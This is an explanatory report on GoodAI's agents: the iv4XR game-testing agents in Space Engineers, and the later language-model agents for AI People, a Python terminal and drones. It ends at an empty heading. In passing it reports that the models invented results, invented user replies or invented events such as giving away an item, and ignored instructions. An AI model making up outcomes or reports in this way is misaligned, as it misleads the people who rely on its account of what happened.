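# GoodAI's language-model agents and Space Engineers

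## Space Engineers and the iv4XR test agents

Space Engineers is a construction game set in space. The player controls an astronaut who mines asteroids and planets for ore and builds ships, vehicles and stations out of ready-made parts. Keen Software House released an alpha version in 2013 and the official version in 2019, and the game had sold more than five million copies by 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *Space Engineers*. Researchers have also used the game to try out software agents, which are programs that observe a situation, choose actions towards a goal and observe the results. The first agents with a detailed public record in Space Engineers were test agents, which play a small part of the game to check that it works as specified.

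Many newer agents are built around a language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. The agent's program describes the current situation in words, and the model's continuation supplies the next step. The test agents had no language model. People wrote their goals and the rules by which they picked an action.

Marek Rosa founded both Keen Software House and GoodAI, an AI research company in Prague that later turned to language models. GoodAI calls Keen its sister company and says it aims to safely speed up progress towards general AI. Unusually for an AI company, it could experiment on a large commercial 3D game, with access to the game's source code and testing team.

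### Blocks, grids and the order of work

A block is a building part, such as an armour plate, a thruster, a door or a reactor. Blocks joined together form a grid, which can be a ship, a vehicle or a station. Each block has a position, orientation, type, mass, inertia, velocity and integrity (how complete or damaged it is), according to *Behavior Driven Development for 3D games* (Pastor Ricós, Marín and colleagues, 2025). What some blocks do also depends on what the player connects them to. For example, a medical room restores the astronaut's health, but it refills oxygen only with an oxygen supply attached.

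In survival mode, the player needs components such as steel plates, motors and computers to build a block. The player places the block and then holds a welder to it until its integrity is full. A grinder reverses this and returns the components. In creative mode, the player can build without gathering materials.

Davidson, Pastor and colleagues (2022) report in *Full integration of the pilots* that a large block cube is 2.5 metres on a side and a small one 0.5 metres, so 125 small cubes fill the space of one large cube. Blocks connect to each other at particular areas called mount points. A welder or grinder works only at close range and only when the cursor points at a solid part of the block, so it does not work on an open door if the cursor points at the gap in the middle.

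These rules mean that blocks must be built in a certain order. Each block needs something to attach to, and the builder needs a clear line to it throughout the welding. *MineCEraft* (2026), a test of language models as builders in Minecraft, gives the classic example that columns must come before the roof. In Space Engineers, building too much too early can also make a position unreachable. In a solid cube three blocks on a side, nobody can reach the centre once the six blocks around it are in place.

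### Why GoodAI wanted agents in the game

The iv4XR agents were brought to Space Engineers to help with testing. Prasetya, Pastor Ricós and colleagues (2022) report in *An Agent-based Approach to Automated Game Testing* that each major release involved more than 10,000 manual tests. The only automated aid was a record-and-replay tool. It recorded a tester's key presses and mouse movements for one or two minutes and took screenshots, then replayed the inputs after a code change and compared the screenshots.

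Accounts differ on how well this worked. GoodAI wrote that the approach worked because the team set the game to behave almost deterministically during tests, and that the main difficulty was recording new cases by hand. Pastor Ricós and colleagues write that recorded scripts proved unreliable in nearly all tests, even in the same scenario and the same version of the game. The second account seems more believable for a physics game, because a replayed recording has no information about where the astronaut is. If the astronaut ends up slightly to the left of where it stood in the recording, every later key press starts from the wrong place.

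The alternative came out of iv4XR (Intelligent Verification/Validation for Extended Reality Based Systems), a European research project that ran from 2019 to 2022. According to GoodAI's *AI and game testing for European extended reality project (iv4XR)* (2021), the EU's Horizon 2020 programme awarded the project over €3.5 million, and GoodAI had seven partners, including Utrecht University and the Universitat Politècnica de València. The three industrial test cases were Space Engineers, a simulated break-in at a nuclear plant, and a system that monitors sensors on structures such as railway bridges. GoodAI mainly worked on the interface to the game, and the universities supplied much of the agent software.

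### Five layers, from the game to the test

The readme of iv4XR's *uuselib*, a code library for these agents, describes the setup as a stack. The bottom layer is the ordinary retail version of the game.

GoodAI's plugin is code that the game loads at start-up. It lets an outside program read the game's state and send it actions over a network connection, using a set of commands called an API. Davidson and colleagues divide the commands into groups. The observer commands return the astronaut's position and health and the properties of nearby blocks. Others move and turn the astronaut, select a tool or a block, and place the block. Administrator commands do things a player can't, such as making blocks appear from nothing or teleporting the astronaut. These are convenient, but a test that relies on them doesn't show that a player could have done the same thing.

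The third layer is the client, a library that turns the plugin's network messages into ordinary functions for a programmer to call. Above it comes the agent library, aplib, which supplies the machinery for goals and decisions, with uuselib adding routines specific to Space Engineers. The test is the top layer, and ideally the only one a tester has to write. (The stack was fragile in one respect: uuselib ran only with version 1.202 of the game.)

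A single movement command acts like one tap on a key, so walking would require sending many commands in quick succession, with no guarantee about their timing. The plugin's developers therefore let a command last for a chosen number of ticks, with 60 ticks per second. Even then, the astronaut sometimes stopped slightly away from the expected spot, especially the first time a scenario loaded.

### Beliefs, goals and tactics

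The agent library borrows from older research on belief-desire-intention agents. Each of the three terms names a data structure. The beliefs are the agent's stored observations, the desires are its goals, and the intention is the goal and method it is currently working on.

The agent repeats a deliberation cycle in which it observes the game, picks an action, carries it out and checks whether the current goal now holds. Prasetya and colleagues explain that the agent keeps stored observations of an object after it goes out of view. The agent can therefore head for a block it passed a minute ago, even if the block is no longer there.

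A goal is a condition that the program can check, such as whether a certain block's integrity is above some level. A tactic is a set of actions with a rule for when each one applies. A typical tactic has these actions, in order of priority: plan a path to the object, follow the path if there is one, explore if the object is nowhere in the known map, and give up if nothing works. People write both the goals and the tactics. *Report describing Functional Test Agents (FTAs)* (Vos, Pastor Ricós and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a goal is too hard for one tactic, a human breaks it into subgoals, each with a tactic known to solve it. In an agent built on a language model, the model can propose the steps itself.

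Davidson and colleagues print one complete test, which they call "Place, Grind, and Weld". Its purpose is to check that a heavy armour block can go up, come down and go up again. The tester first names the block type, the saved world to load and the toolbar slots for the block, a welder and a grinder. Then comes the chain of goals:

1. The astronaut stands at a given starting point, to within 0.05 units.
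2. The astronaut is a set distance from a second point. The tactic is to walk forward.
3. A new block of the chosen type exists. The tactic is to build one.
4. The block's integrity is below 10 percent. The tactic is to take out the grinder, wait half a second and start grinding.
5. The block's integrity is back at 100 percent. The tactic is the same, with the welder.

After each of the last two goals, the tester had to add a dummy step, always counted as solved, just to switch the tool off. Otherwise, the astronaut would keep grinding.

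According to the manual, tool speed is the product of the scenario's multiplier, the tool's own multiplier, a base rate and the quarter-second tool cycle. With default settings and the second-grade tools of this test, the grinder's speed is 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 and the welder's is 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the repair takes twice as long as the demolition, other things equal.

The program allows the agent about 1,500 cycles. At the end, it checks each goal, and the test passes only if all of them succeeded.

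A passed test is fairly informative, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the game or in the agent. Prasetya and colleagues had this problem with Lab Recruits, a small maze game made for the project, where about half of the automatically generated tests failed. The reasons they give are that agents ran out of time or could not reach a position, neither of which is a bug in the maze.

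### What the agents did in Space Engineers

The same 2022 report covers three games, and for Space Engineers it describes a different kind of agent. The team connected the plugin to TESTAR, an existing tool that tests software without a script by repeatedly checking which actions are available and picking one. Some actions were single commands, such as taking one step or turning once. Others combined several commands, such as turning towards a block, walking or flying to it, taking out a tool and using it. TESTAR chose among them at random, giving priority to objects it had not yet tried.

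Getting around was the hard part. Many games can export a map of the surfaces a character can walk on, and Space Engineers cannot, so the agent had to work out a map from the shapes of the blocks it saw, including the places it could reach only by jet-pack. (A Utrecht master's thesis, *Automated Testing Agent Movement through 3D Environments with Omnidirectional Movement*, later took up this one problem. It stores the world as nested cubes that the agent can update as it observes more.)

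TESTAR monitored the game for crashes, freezes and error messages as it moved around. Vos and colleagues added checks that integrity rises under the welder and falls under the grinder, that a medical room restores health, and that the jet-pack does not switch itself on or off. In one run of about three minutes on a small level, the agent found one bug, in the jet-pack. The report's strong figures come from another game, a 2D dungeon of about 1,200 lines of code, where agent play raised the share of code the tests exercised from 18.8 to 88.4 percent.

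Pastor Ricós, Marín and colleagues (2024), in *Scriptless Testing for an Industrial 3D Sandbox Game*, went on to study the TESTAR agent in Space Engineers by itself. They judged it by spatial coverage, which is how much of a level it reaches and what it discovers there, and concluded that it explores effectively without a script. A related study, *Scriptless test exploration of 3D computer games*, reports a significant gain in the same measure across Lab Recruits and Space Engineers. Coverage is a sensible goal for a tester, which has to reach a place to find bugs there. But it is weak evidence of competence at the game, because an agent can visit every corner of a station and grind a piece off each wall without any plan.

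A less adventurous project came closest to everyday use at Keen. It aimed to automate part of the regression suite, a fixed list of checks that testers worked through before a release to confirm that old features still worked. Pastor Ricós and colleagues count 1,322 tests and about 96 hours of manual effort, which the team had time for only once every three or four months. The researchers let testers write tests in a restricted form of English, using "given" for the situation, "when" for the astronaut's action and "then" for the expected result. A tool named Cucumber links each sentence to code that calls the plugin.

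One of these tests loads a prepared level and confirms that the astronaut carries no components. The astronaut then has ten seconds to grind down the block in front. The test passes if the inventory holds exactly 30 steel plates, 5 computers, 4 motors, 3 medical components, 2 construction components and 1 display.

The team automated 236 of the 1,322 tests this way and estimated that this saved about 17 hours per run. The automated tests also caught a bug in the astronaut's magnetic boots. The authors acknowledge that they ran no controlled experiment, and they may have based the estimate simply on the share of tests automated, since 236 tests are 18 percent of the suite and 17 hours are 18 percent of the 96 hours the full suite takes. GoodAI had earlier announced a larger saving. Its *AI in Games* (2022) reported 28 hours saved and another 68 to come, which adds up to the full 96. By 2025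 the authors, two of whom worked at GoodAI, were arguing against trying to replace the human testers at all.

The automated tests could check numbers such as position, health and inventory, but could not reliably judge an animation, a texture or a sound. Collisions turn out differently each time, so a person still has to decide whether a crash looked right. Players also combine blocks in ways that no list of tests covers. One player removed the block that joined a station to an asteroid, and the whole station moved inside the asteroid.

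Those 236 tests call the plugin's commands directly, in a fixed order, from a spot where the team has already put the astronaut. They hardly use the deliberation described above. The time saved is therefore much stronger evidence for the value of the plugin and of access to the game's internal data than for the value of agents that reason about what to do.

The 2025 extension uses the goals and tactics again, for longer tests. In one, the agent finds its way to a medical room, takes off its helmet until its health drops below 90, and then uses the room until its health is above 99.99. In another, it starts in a survival world and has to collect what it needs to build a basic assembler, a machine that makes components. Videos of both tests show that the method can work, but not how often it does. The second test involves building only one block, but it is the closest any of these agents came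 to building as a player would.

### Putting the blocks in order

*Automated Testing of Agent-Driven Construction in 3D Environments* (Marais, 2025), a Utrecht master's thesis, extends iv4XR with a planner for building structures of many blocks and tries it out in Space Engineers. Wishnu Prasetya, the first author of the 2022 report, supervised the thesis. Marais has in mind automated play-testing and better non-player characters (NPCs), the game characters that software controls. The planner decides the order in which to place the blocks. Marais considers this the most important part of such a system, because a bad order leads to mistakes or makes it impossible to continue building.

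The finished structure can be pictured as a network, with a line between any two blocks that touch. A depth-first order starts with one block, then places a neighbour of that block, then a neighbour of the second, and continues until the latest block has no unplaced neighbours. It then goes back to the most recent block that still has one. A breadth-first order, the usual alternative, places all the neighbours of the first block, then all of their neighbours, and so on. In both orders, each new block touches one that is already there, which prevents the simplest failure, a block with nothing to attach to.

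Marais found that many sequences are valid but differ in efficiency, and that a depth-first approach was the best-performing base. One likely reason is that the next block in a depth-first order is usually right beside the last one, so the astronaut barely has to move. *MineCEraft* shows how much extra walking a poor order can cause. Agents that plan with a simple program loop tend to lay a row of ten bricks from left to right, then walk back to start the second row at the left. Laying the second row from right to left would replace that walk of about nine steps with a single step.

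Depth-first order does not solve the problem of access, though. In the three-by-three cube, a depth-first path can wind around the outside and fill all six places next to the centre before it gets to the centre, which is then out of reach. This fits with Marais's other finding, that the sequence became much more consistent and robust when the planner also considered what he calls situational awareness.

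## GoodAI's turn to language models and what it showed, 2021–2024

While the iv4XR partners were writing test agents for Space Engineers, GoodAI's own researchers were working towards general AI, a single system that could learn most of the intellectual work people do. GoodAI published a design called Badger in December 2019 and a paper on a later version, Memetic Badger, in October 2021. Badger treats an AI system as a collective of small agents. In Memetic Badger, each agent acts on a set of memes, pieces of know-how that can spread between agents roughly as customs spread among people.

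*Review of 2022 & Plans for 2023* (Rosa, 2023) describes the simulations that followed. Up to 100,000 agents ran at once on a graphics processor, at more than 30 steps per second, each trying to survive by gathering food and saving energy. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents would form groups and cooperate. Large groups did form, and they moved in a coordinated way and used energy better than single agents. The agents were still far from being able to take an instruction and carry it out.

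### Why Rosa changed course

In January 2024, Rosa wrote in *My review of 2023 & Plans and predictions for 2024* that for many years he had little faith in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He thought such models could neither generalise nor go on learning, so GoodAI built its own architectures. Later that year, he said in an interview (Kabát, 2024, *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*) that even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had left him unconvinced. He said its successor, GPT-3, changed his mind because it could generalise beyond its training data.

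In 2021 and 2022, GoodAI was working on a game about software-controlled characters, first called AI Game and later AI People. During this work, the team realised that a language model could serve as an agent's reasoning engine, with other software making up for what the model lacked. Rosa did not consider this general AI, but he liked that his team could now look for what was missing and design around it, for example by adding long-term memory or improving the planning.

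GPT-3 had resolved only one of Rosa's two objections. In the same January 2024 review, he repeats the other, that language models cannot learn continually because they learn only from what is in the prompt. GoodAI tried to get around this limitation with long-term memory, a store outside the model that keeps past events and skills for later prompts.

GoodAI's own architectures were at level 2 or 3 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use). As Rosa describes the decision, the company could carry on with them and risk needing another 20 years while language models flourished, or it could adapt. He gives no calculation for the 20 years, but the argument hardly depends on the number, because language models already worked and universities and other companies were building tools around them. With Badger, GoodAI would have had to do nearly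 all of that work itself.

The change took longer than this account suggests. Rosa (2023), in *Introducing our work on general-purpose LLM Agents*, says the new path began in 2021, but the first entry for language models in GoodAI's own timeline is from November 2022. In April 2023 Rosa still planned to develop Memetic Badger further and listed it among the three main uses of his time. He did not describe a shift in the company's main approach until the January 2024 review. He dated the shift to 2023, and even then wrote of moving "slightly away" from Memetic Badger. GoodAI seems to have found the new approach in 2021–2022 and reorganised around it a year or more later.

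### The aims, and the products on the way

GoodAI's long-term goal stayed the same. In posts from 2023 and 2024, Rosa described its mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe, and mentioned work on agents that can improve themselves and "solve any task that a human can". GoodAI meant its commercial products to be steps toward that goal, and by January 2024 it had three: AI People; a personal assistant called Charlie Mnemonic; and Groundstation, a platform for controlling fleets of drones.

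In that month's review, Rosa also wrote that GoodAI's primary objective had always been practical products, not only scientific inquiry. This is hard to reconcile with his interview with Kabát, in which he said he had founded the company to do basic research. The emphasis on products looks more like a result of the turn to language models than an original aim.

A game suited the new approach because mistakes in it did little harm. Rosa (2024), in *AI People*, adds that a game let GoodAI match the demands on the agents to what models could do at the time.

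### AI People

AI People began in 2019 as an idea for a game in which the player teaches NPCs. After many prototypes, the team settled on NPCs driven by language models in about 2021. It first used GPT-3 and two openly available models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and later did most of its prototyping on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rosa was the creative director, but the Space Engineers team did not work on the game. GoodAI built it on Unity, a widely used commercial engine, instead of Keen's own engine, so an agent that works in AI People has no ready-made way to interact with the blocks and grids of Space Engineers.

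GoodAI announced the game on 29 April 2024 and released an alpha version on 19 September. The alpha had three maps and more than ten prepared scenarios. A player could also create a scenario by describing the situation and characters in plain text and listing objectives, which the NPCs followed one by one. In such a scenario, the language model generated what the characters said and did, but a person had already decided the order of the main events. The alpha is therefore not much evidence that a language model could plan a long task by itself. The iv4XR testers had likewise written out the chain of goals for their agents.

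Sessions lasted ten minutes at most and had no end goals. They consisted mainly of social interaction and simple use of objects. Rosa (2024), in *AI People Alpha Officially Released!*, called the game "essentially a proof of concept" and warned players about limitations and unpredictable behaviour. A subscription cost $10 a month and included 1,000 credits for running the models in a data centre. In December 2024 GoodAI added an option to run a model on the player's own computer.

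Before the release, Rosa wrote frankly about the difficulties in *Why haven't we seen any mainstream games utilizing LLM-driven AI NPCs?* (2024), estimating that a polished product takes 1,000 times more effort than a simple proof of concept. Each player uses thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per hour, which someone has to pay for. The context window was too small to hold the history of a scene consistently. Models ignored some instructions and made things up. For instance, an NPC might mention handing over an item that it had never given to anyone. Rosa also thought that models might need vision before they could reason well about space. Of these problems, spatial reasoning matters most for a construction game, where an agent has to know which side of a block is free and whether it can reach that side.

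GoodAI took AI People offline on 30 April 2025, a little over seven months after the alpha came out. In the closure announcement, *AI People* (2025), the company said it wanted to rethink the game, described the project as "very much alive" and offered players a full refund. It set no date for a return. GoodAI's posts since then, up to August 2026, are mostly about drones, and none announces a reopening.

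### Forecasts on planning and alignment

In his January 2024 review, Rosa predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year with ten times better reasoning, which would bring the field closer to "LLM agents who can create and execute long-term plans reliably". In his March essay *Solo creators enhanced by a legion of AI agents*, he still listed the lack of long-term planning among the limits of such agents, along with frequent errors and slow processing. He expected solutions to all of them in the near future.

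The timing was wrong, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but agents built on newer models can now work through long programming jobs with little help, so the direction was right. Rosa's own agents in games have not reached that stage. In May 2026, he listed a "multi-action agentic loop", meaning an agent carrying out several actions in a row, as a next step for Stompie, his AI character in Space Engineers 2 (Rosa, 2026). This reflects his progress on one experiment and is little evidence of what the best models can do.

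Rosa's other forecast was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. He bet that more powerful models would be easier to align than weaker ones. He also did not expect the orthogonality thesis to hold, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. These predictions are less closely connected than Rosa makes them sound. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if the models companies train become easier to align as they improve. GoodAI's demonstrations don't settle either question, because they were about whether agents could complete tasks and remember things.

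### What GoodAI demonstrated

In June 2023, Rosa presented the technology behind AI People at the ML Prague conference and at a summer school in Cambridge. Laub (2023), who attended the Prague talk, noted in *Impressions and Links from MlPrague 2023 & AGI 2023* that the agents could plan and carry out a goal and had long-term memory.

GoodAI then gave two demonstrations outside games. *HALLM* (2023) introduced an agent that works in a Python terminal, where a programmer types code line by line and sees the result of each line. A week later, GoodAI showed a language-model agent that had learned to fly a drone from a user's instructions. Rosa (2023) called it an early prototype in *LLM Agent taught to control drones*.

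The Groundstation demonstrations in South Africa should be interpreted more cautiously. In *Embodied collectives*, Rosa (2023) lists patrolling, tracking and automatic take-off among the platform's functions, and none of these needs a language model. In his January 2024 review, he wrote that GoodAI had also tested the platform with its personal assistant in South Africa, but he did not say which flights the assistant controlled.

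| Date | Environment | Task | Result | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Early version of AI People | Characters pursue goals and remember events | Rosa explained the method in two talks | Slides from Prague, which GoodAI posted, and the Cambridge presentation |
| 24 August 2023 | Python terminal | Use an unfamiliar piece of code to reach a goal; ask the user for a haiku topic | The agent responded to errors and found its way to the goal | GoodAI's post, videos and code |
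| 1 September 2023 | Drone, through its API | Fly a square and a circle; sweep an area between four GPS points | The agent flew the patterns after detailed teaching | Rosa's post and videos, some at 4 or 16 times normal speed |
| 5 October 2023 | Groundstation drones, South Africa | Patrol; follow a person; pass a sighting to another drone | The drones flew the missions, with a person confirming each next action | Rosa's post and videos |
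| February 2024 | LTM Benchmark, a test of long-term memory in one very long conversation | Keep track of facts and update them | In the larger version, GoodAI's agents did 13 percent better than GPT-4 Turbo | Rosa's post, code and data |
| 1 March 2024 | Charlie Mnemonic | Remember a user's facts, instructions and skills | A working assistant built on GPT-4 | Rosa's post and code |
| 19 September 2024 | AI People alpha | Act out short scenarios with the player | Subscribers could play it | Rosa's post, a trailer and the game |

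Only the memory benchmark has a score. For the terminal and drone agents, GoodAI published videos of tasks the agents eventually completed, but didn't say how many attempts failed. The terminal agent is easier to check than the drone agent because anyone with access to OpenAI's models can run its code. GoodAI's *HALLM* code page describes it as a prototype for evaluating how a language model performs in a terminal.

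The drone tasks come closest to what an agent in Space Engineers would have to do, since they involve positions in real space. But a drone that flies a square in open air only has to reach four corners in order. It doesn't have to attach anything, and reaching one corner never makes a later one unreachable.

### Space Engineers in the same years

There is no known public demonstration of a language-model agent playing or building in Space Engineers in 2023 or 2024. None of GoodAI's posts about AI in games from July 2023 to April 2025 has Space Engineers in its title, and Laub's notes on the Prague talk do not mention the game either. In his January 2024 review, Rosa listed the talks from the game's tenth-anniversary party under VRAGE3, Keen's new engine, and covered language-model agents separately. In a December 2024 interview with Kabát, Rosa discussed AI People and Space Engineers 2 but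 did not describe such an agent in either Space Engineers game. The announcement of AI People included a question about how that game and Space Engineers were connected, and Rosa answered only that GoodAI and Keen were sister companies.

Two other projects from the period are easy to confuse with a language-model agent that plays Space Engineers. A GoodAI grant led to an open-source spaceship generator for the game in 2022, but the generator doesn't have to play the game to produce its designs. In 2023 Keen released Automatons, an update that let grids do more automatically. Rosa described it as a basis for further work on NPCs and did not mention language models.

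The only hint of something more is in the comments under *Prometheus* (Rosa, 2025), a November 2025 post about GoodAI's newer drones, which a language model controls. A reader asked when such an algorithm would come to the pirate drones in Space Engineers. Someone, apparently Rosa since a later comment addresses him by name, replied that NPCs, both "characters & grids", were planned for a later stage of development, and added, "We already have some prototypes from 2-3 years back." Those prototypes would date from roughly late 2022 to late 2023.

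The question was about language models, but Rosa did not say whether the prototypes used them or what the prototypes could do. Keen was also working on Automatons at about that time, so the grid prototypes may well have run on ordinary game code.

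## How the 2023 agents planned, acted and remembered

Rosa gave no details of the Space Engineers prototypes, but between July and September 2023 he and GoodAI published the designs of three agents that worked outside that game. One controlled the characters in AI People, one worked in a Python terminal, and one flew a drone. In all three, a program turns the language model's reply into an action, saves anything the agent should remember and puts it back into a later prompt.

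### Characters in AI People

For AI People, designers described each character's personality in plain text. The program added the character's observations and recent events, and the model generated what such a person would do next. The program then translated this into one of the game's available actions. Because the model's replies aren't limited to the game's fixed list of actions, some will have no equivalent.

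In Rosa's July 2023 description of the planning method, the agent first checks whether atomic actions are enough to reach the goal. If so, it makes a plan from them; otherwise, it splits the goal into simpler tasks and repeats the process for each one, until the game can carry out every remaining task directly.

Suppose a character wants to make dinner for a friend. The game has no action for that, so the agent splits the goal into getting food, cooking it and inviting the friend over. Getting food is still too much for one action, so the agent splits it into walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out the eggs. If there are no eggs, the plan fails and the agent has to revise it, perhaps by having the character ask the friend to bring some. When a task succeeds, the agent moves on to a new goal.

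Splitting a goal this way ensures that the game can carry out each piece, but the pieces together may not achieve the goal. A person split the goals for the iv4XR test agents, while in AI People the model did it, and the only way to test its plan was to run it in the game.

The characters' long-term memory was a vector database, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can find them even if they share no words. GoodAI stored conversations, thoughts, plans, actions, observations and skills there. The program considered each memory's context, recency, importance and relevance when choosing what to put back into the prompt.

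Relevance alone would not be enough to pick the right memory. If a character hears in the morning that the key is in the kitchen and in the afternoon that it is in the garage, both memories are equally relevant to finding the key, and only recency favours the second. Rosa did not publish how the program weighed the four factors. The weighting matters because a memory the program does not retrieve has no effect on what the character does.

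Rosa listed several limits of the design. Small changes to a prompt could lead to very different replies, and some replies were irrelevant or made no sense. The limited context window made complex situations harder to handle, and the agents worked only with text. Sensitivity to small changes is especially awkward for a game agent because its prompt includes observations that change at every step.

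### HALLM and the Python terminal

GoodAI published HALLM on 24 August 2023. It addresses the narrower problem of getting a chat model to work through a task step by step. In early tests, GoodAI had found three faults. The models tried to give a full answer at once, even when the task needed working out or the instructions were unclear. When they got stuck, they rarely asked for help or looked into the cause. When they had to wait for a result, they often made up the result or even the user's reply.

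GoodAI's solution was to make the whole exchange look like a session in a Python terminal. Programmers who use a terminal type something, look at the result and then decide what to type next. GoodAI also chose Python because it is so popular that a language model should know it well. The procedure goes like this:

1. The user's request appears in the session as a comment, which is text that Python ignores.
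2. The model generates one or more lines of Python.
3. The program runs the lines one at a time until one of them produces output, such as printed text or an error message.
4. The program stops there and deletes any lines it has not yet run from the model's reply.
5. It sends the output to the model as the next message, and the model continues from that point.

Chat models are trained on conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns. HALLM follows this format, labeling the code as the assistant's messages and the terminal's output as the user's replies.

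The deletion in step 4 is useful because the deleted code may rest on a wrong guess. Suppose the user wants the average price in a file of sales. The model writes four lines, which load the file, print the column names, calculate the average of a column called "price" and print the answer. The program runs the first two lines, stops because the second has printed something, and deletes the last two from the conversation. The column turns out to be called "cost", so the model writes new lines with that name. If the old lines had stayed, the model might well have used the wrong name again, because it would have been continuing a text that contained it.

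This deals fairly directly with two of the faults. The model can still write a complete answer in one go, but only the part up to the first output takes effect. If the model invents a result further down, the program deletes it and supplies the real one.

The remedy for lack of initiative is weaker. Python's built-in `input` function asks the user a question, so the agent in HALLM can ask for help by writing another line of code. In one of GoodAI's videos, it does this to get a topic for a haiku. Error messages also give the model something specific to investigate. In another video, the agent adjusts its code as it runs into errors with an unfamiliar Python object. But the model still has to decide to ask or investigate, and the videos don't show how often it does.

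Only output interrupts the code, so if a line does the wrong thing without printing anything, the error goes unnoticed and the program runs the next line. The program also can't undo a line it has already run, which is usually harmless for a calculation but less so for a command that moves a drone or uses up steel plates. The model decides when the task is complete and ends it by calling a function named `done`, and nothing else in the design checks that decision.

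Later evidence supports GoodAI's choice of Python code as the format for its agents' actions. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared code with widely used alternatives on 17 language models and found success rates up to 20 percent higher with code. The agents in that study could also revise their actions after seeing the results. The study did not test GoodAI's rule of stopping at the first output and deleting the rest.

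HALLM had no long-term memory. It could learn from its mistakes only as long as they still fitted into the context window.

### The drone agent

A week later, GoodAI presented an agent that used HALLM as one stage in a longer chain. An earlier stage retrieved memories, and the HALLM stage, now called TerminalAction, used them to write and run Python code. Other stages kept the terminal session going and created new memories. Each stage determined what information it needed, whether to call the language model and with what prompt, and what to save. One reply to the user could involve several calls to the model.

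Rosa explains the chain as a way around the model's weaknesses. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, its context window has a fixed size, and it gives too little weight to some instructions in a prompt. Dividing the work gives each call less to deal with, but a mistake in one stage carries over to the next. If the first stage fails to retrieve a rule about the drone's commands, TerminalAction will write its code without it.

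The agent had a working memory for information passed between stages and a long-term memory for what it might need later. Its episodic memory, a record of past events, let it connect a new situation with an earlier one, such as a mistake it had made during teaching. Rosa writes that the agent could manage contradictory and outdated memories, but his post gives no measurements of this. GoodAI did not publish a test of that ability until February 2024, with its memory benchmark.

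The agent also saved skills as Python functions, named pieces of code that it could rerun with different values. With a function for flying to a given point, for example, it could fly a square by running the function four times. GoodAI encouraged the agent to write functions, and Rosa reports that it then did so without being specifically asked. A function is more dependable than a written description of a skill because the model doesn't have to work out the code again each time. But if the function contains a mistake, the agent repeats it every time it runs the function.

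At the start, the agent knew nothing about the drone's API. The user told it the exact web address to contact and the exact form and content of the requests to send. It then learned to fly several patterns:

- **A square.** The agent built on the commands it had just learned, recovering from errors and false assumptions along the way.
- **A circle with a radius of 50 metres.** The centre was the drone's current position. The user had to tell the agent to use blocking commands, which wait until the drone has finished a movement. With the other kind, the code carries on immediately, so it could send the drone to the next point before it had reached the last one.
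- **A search of an area between four GPS points.** The user first sent the drone to each point and asked the agent to remember it under a name. The user then explained the pattern, a zigzag of corridors 10 metres wide. In a square field 100 metres on a side, that would take ten passes.

The flight patterns themselves were not the new part. Microsoft described giving ChatGPT a set of functions for controlling a real drone, with which it wrote a zigzag flight for inspecting shelves. It also asked questions when instructions were ambiguous. What GoodAI added was that the agent learned the commands during the conversation and kept them for later. (In another of GoodAI's videos, where the user talks to the agent aloud, the agent already has a list of functions, so that one is closer to Microsoft's setup.)

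In October 2023, GoodAI wrote that its agents had learned to use the API of Groundstation, its drone platform, "guided merely by natural language instructions from the developers". Rosa's September post shows that such instructions could include the exact address and format of a request. A user without a programmer's knowledge could not have taught an agent in the same way. Rosa gave no success rates for any of the patterns.

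### A 30-step build in Space Engineers

All three designs let the agent try again after a failure. The following calculation, which is not a GoodAI result, illustrates how much this could matter in construction.

Suppose an agent builds a small ship in Space Engineers in 30 steps, such as placing a block or welding it. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes all 30 and finishes the ship about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545).

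Now suppose that the program detects every failure and the agent retries the failed step once, again with a 98 percent chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance of finishing all 30 steps is 0.9996³⁰ ≈ 0.988, or about 99 percent, even though the agent is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt than before.

Nearly all of this improvement depends on detecting failures. If the program detects only half of them, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.9898, and the agent finishes about 74 percent of the time.

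Some building errors are easy to detect. According to the Space Engineers Wiki's *Welder (Tool)* page, welding progresses only if the player has supplied the components for the current stage, and the stages must be completed in order. If a motor is missing, the block's integrity stops rising. The iv4XR plugin reports integrity as a number, so a program could detect this immediately. Judging by eye would be less reliable, because a block goes through three to five visible stages during welding (Space Engineers Wiki, *Category:Blocks*), and one that looks nearly complete may not work yet.

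Other errors would pass a check of position and integrity. A thruster can be in the right place and fully welded but face the wrong way. According to the Space Engineers Wiki, an atmospheric thruster does nothing in space, an ion thruster can drop to 30 percent of its power in an atmosphere, and a hydrogen thruster needs a conveyor connection to a hydrogen supply. If thruster damage is switched on, the flame also harms blocks behind the thruster, but only when the thruster is running. The game accepts all of these placements, so an agent that waits for an error message, as HALLM does, would carry on building.

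A ship can also fail to fly even if every block is right. According to the wiki, a large atmospheric thruster on a small-grid ship produces up to 576 kilonewtons, but only about 90 percent of that, or 518, near the ground. A 120,000-kilogram ship weighs about 1,177 kilonewtons in Earth-like gravity, so it needs at least three such thrusters pointing down to lift off. An agent that planned for two would complete every step, but the ship wouldn't take off.

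An agent could detect some faults in conveyors, the tubes that carry items between blocks, by reading their status lights. According to the Space Engineers Wiki, a tube's light is red when the grid has no power and yellow when the tube is unconnected. The light is green when the tube has power and a connection, even if the tube is too small for the items, and some conveyor parts have no light. To find the remaining faults, the agent would have to test what it has built by sending an item through the tube or briefly firing the thruster.

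Retrying also helps only if the second attempt is different. An agent that has misunderstood which way a thruster pushes will probably install it backwards twice, and do the same with the next one. When the agent finds that it can't reach the centre of a solid cube, it has to change the plan and remove a block first.

### How they compare with the iv4XR agents

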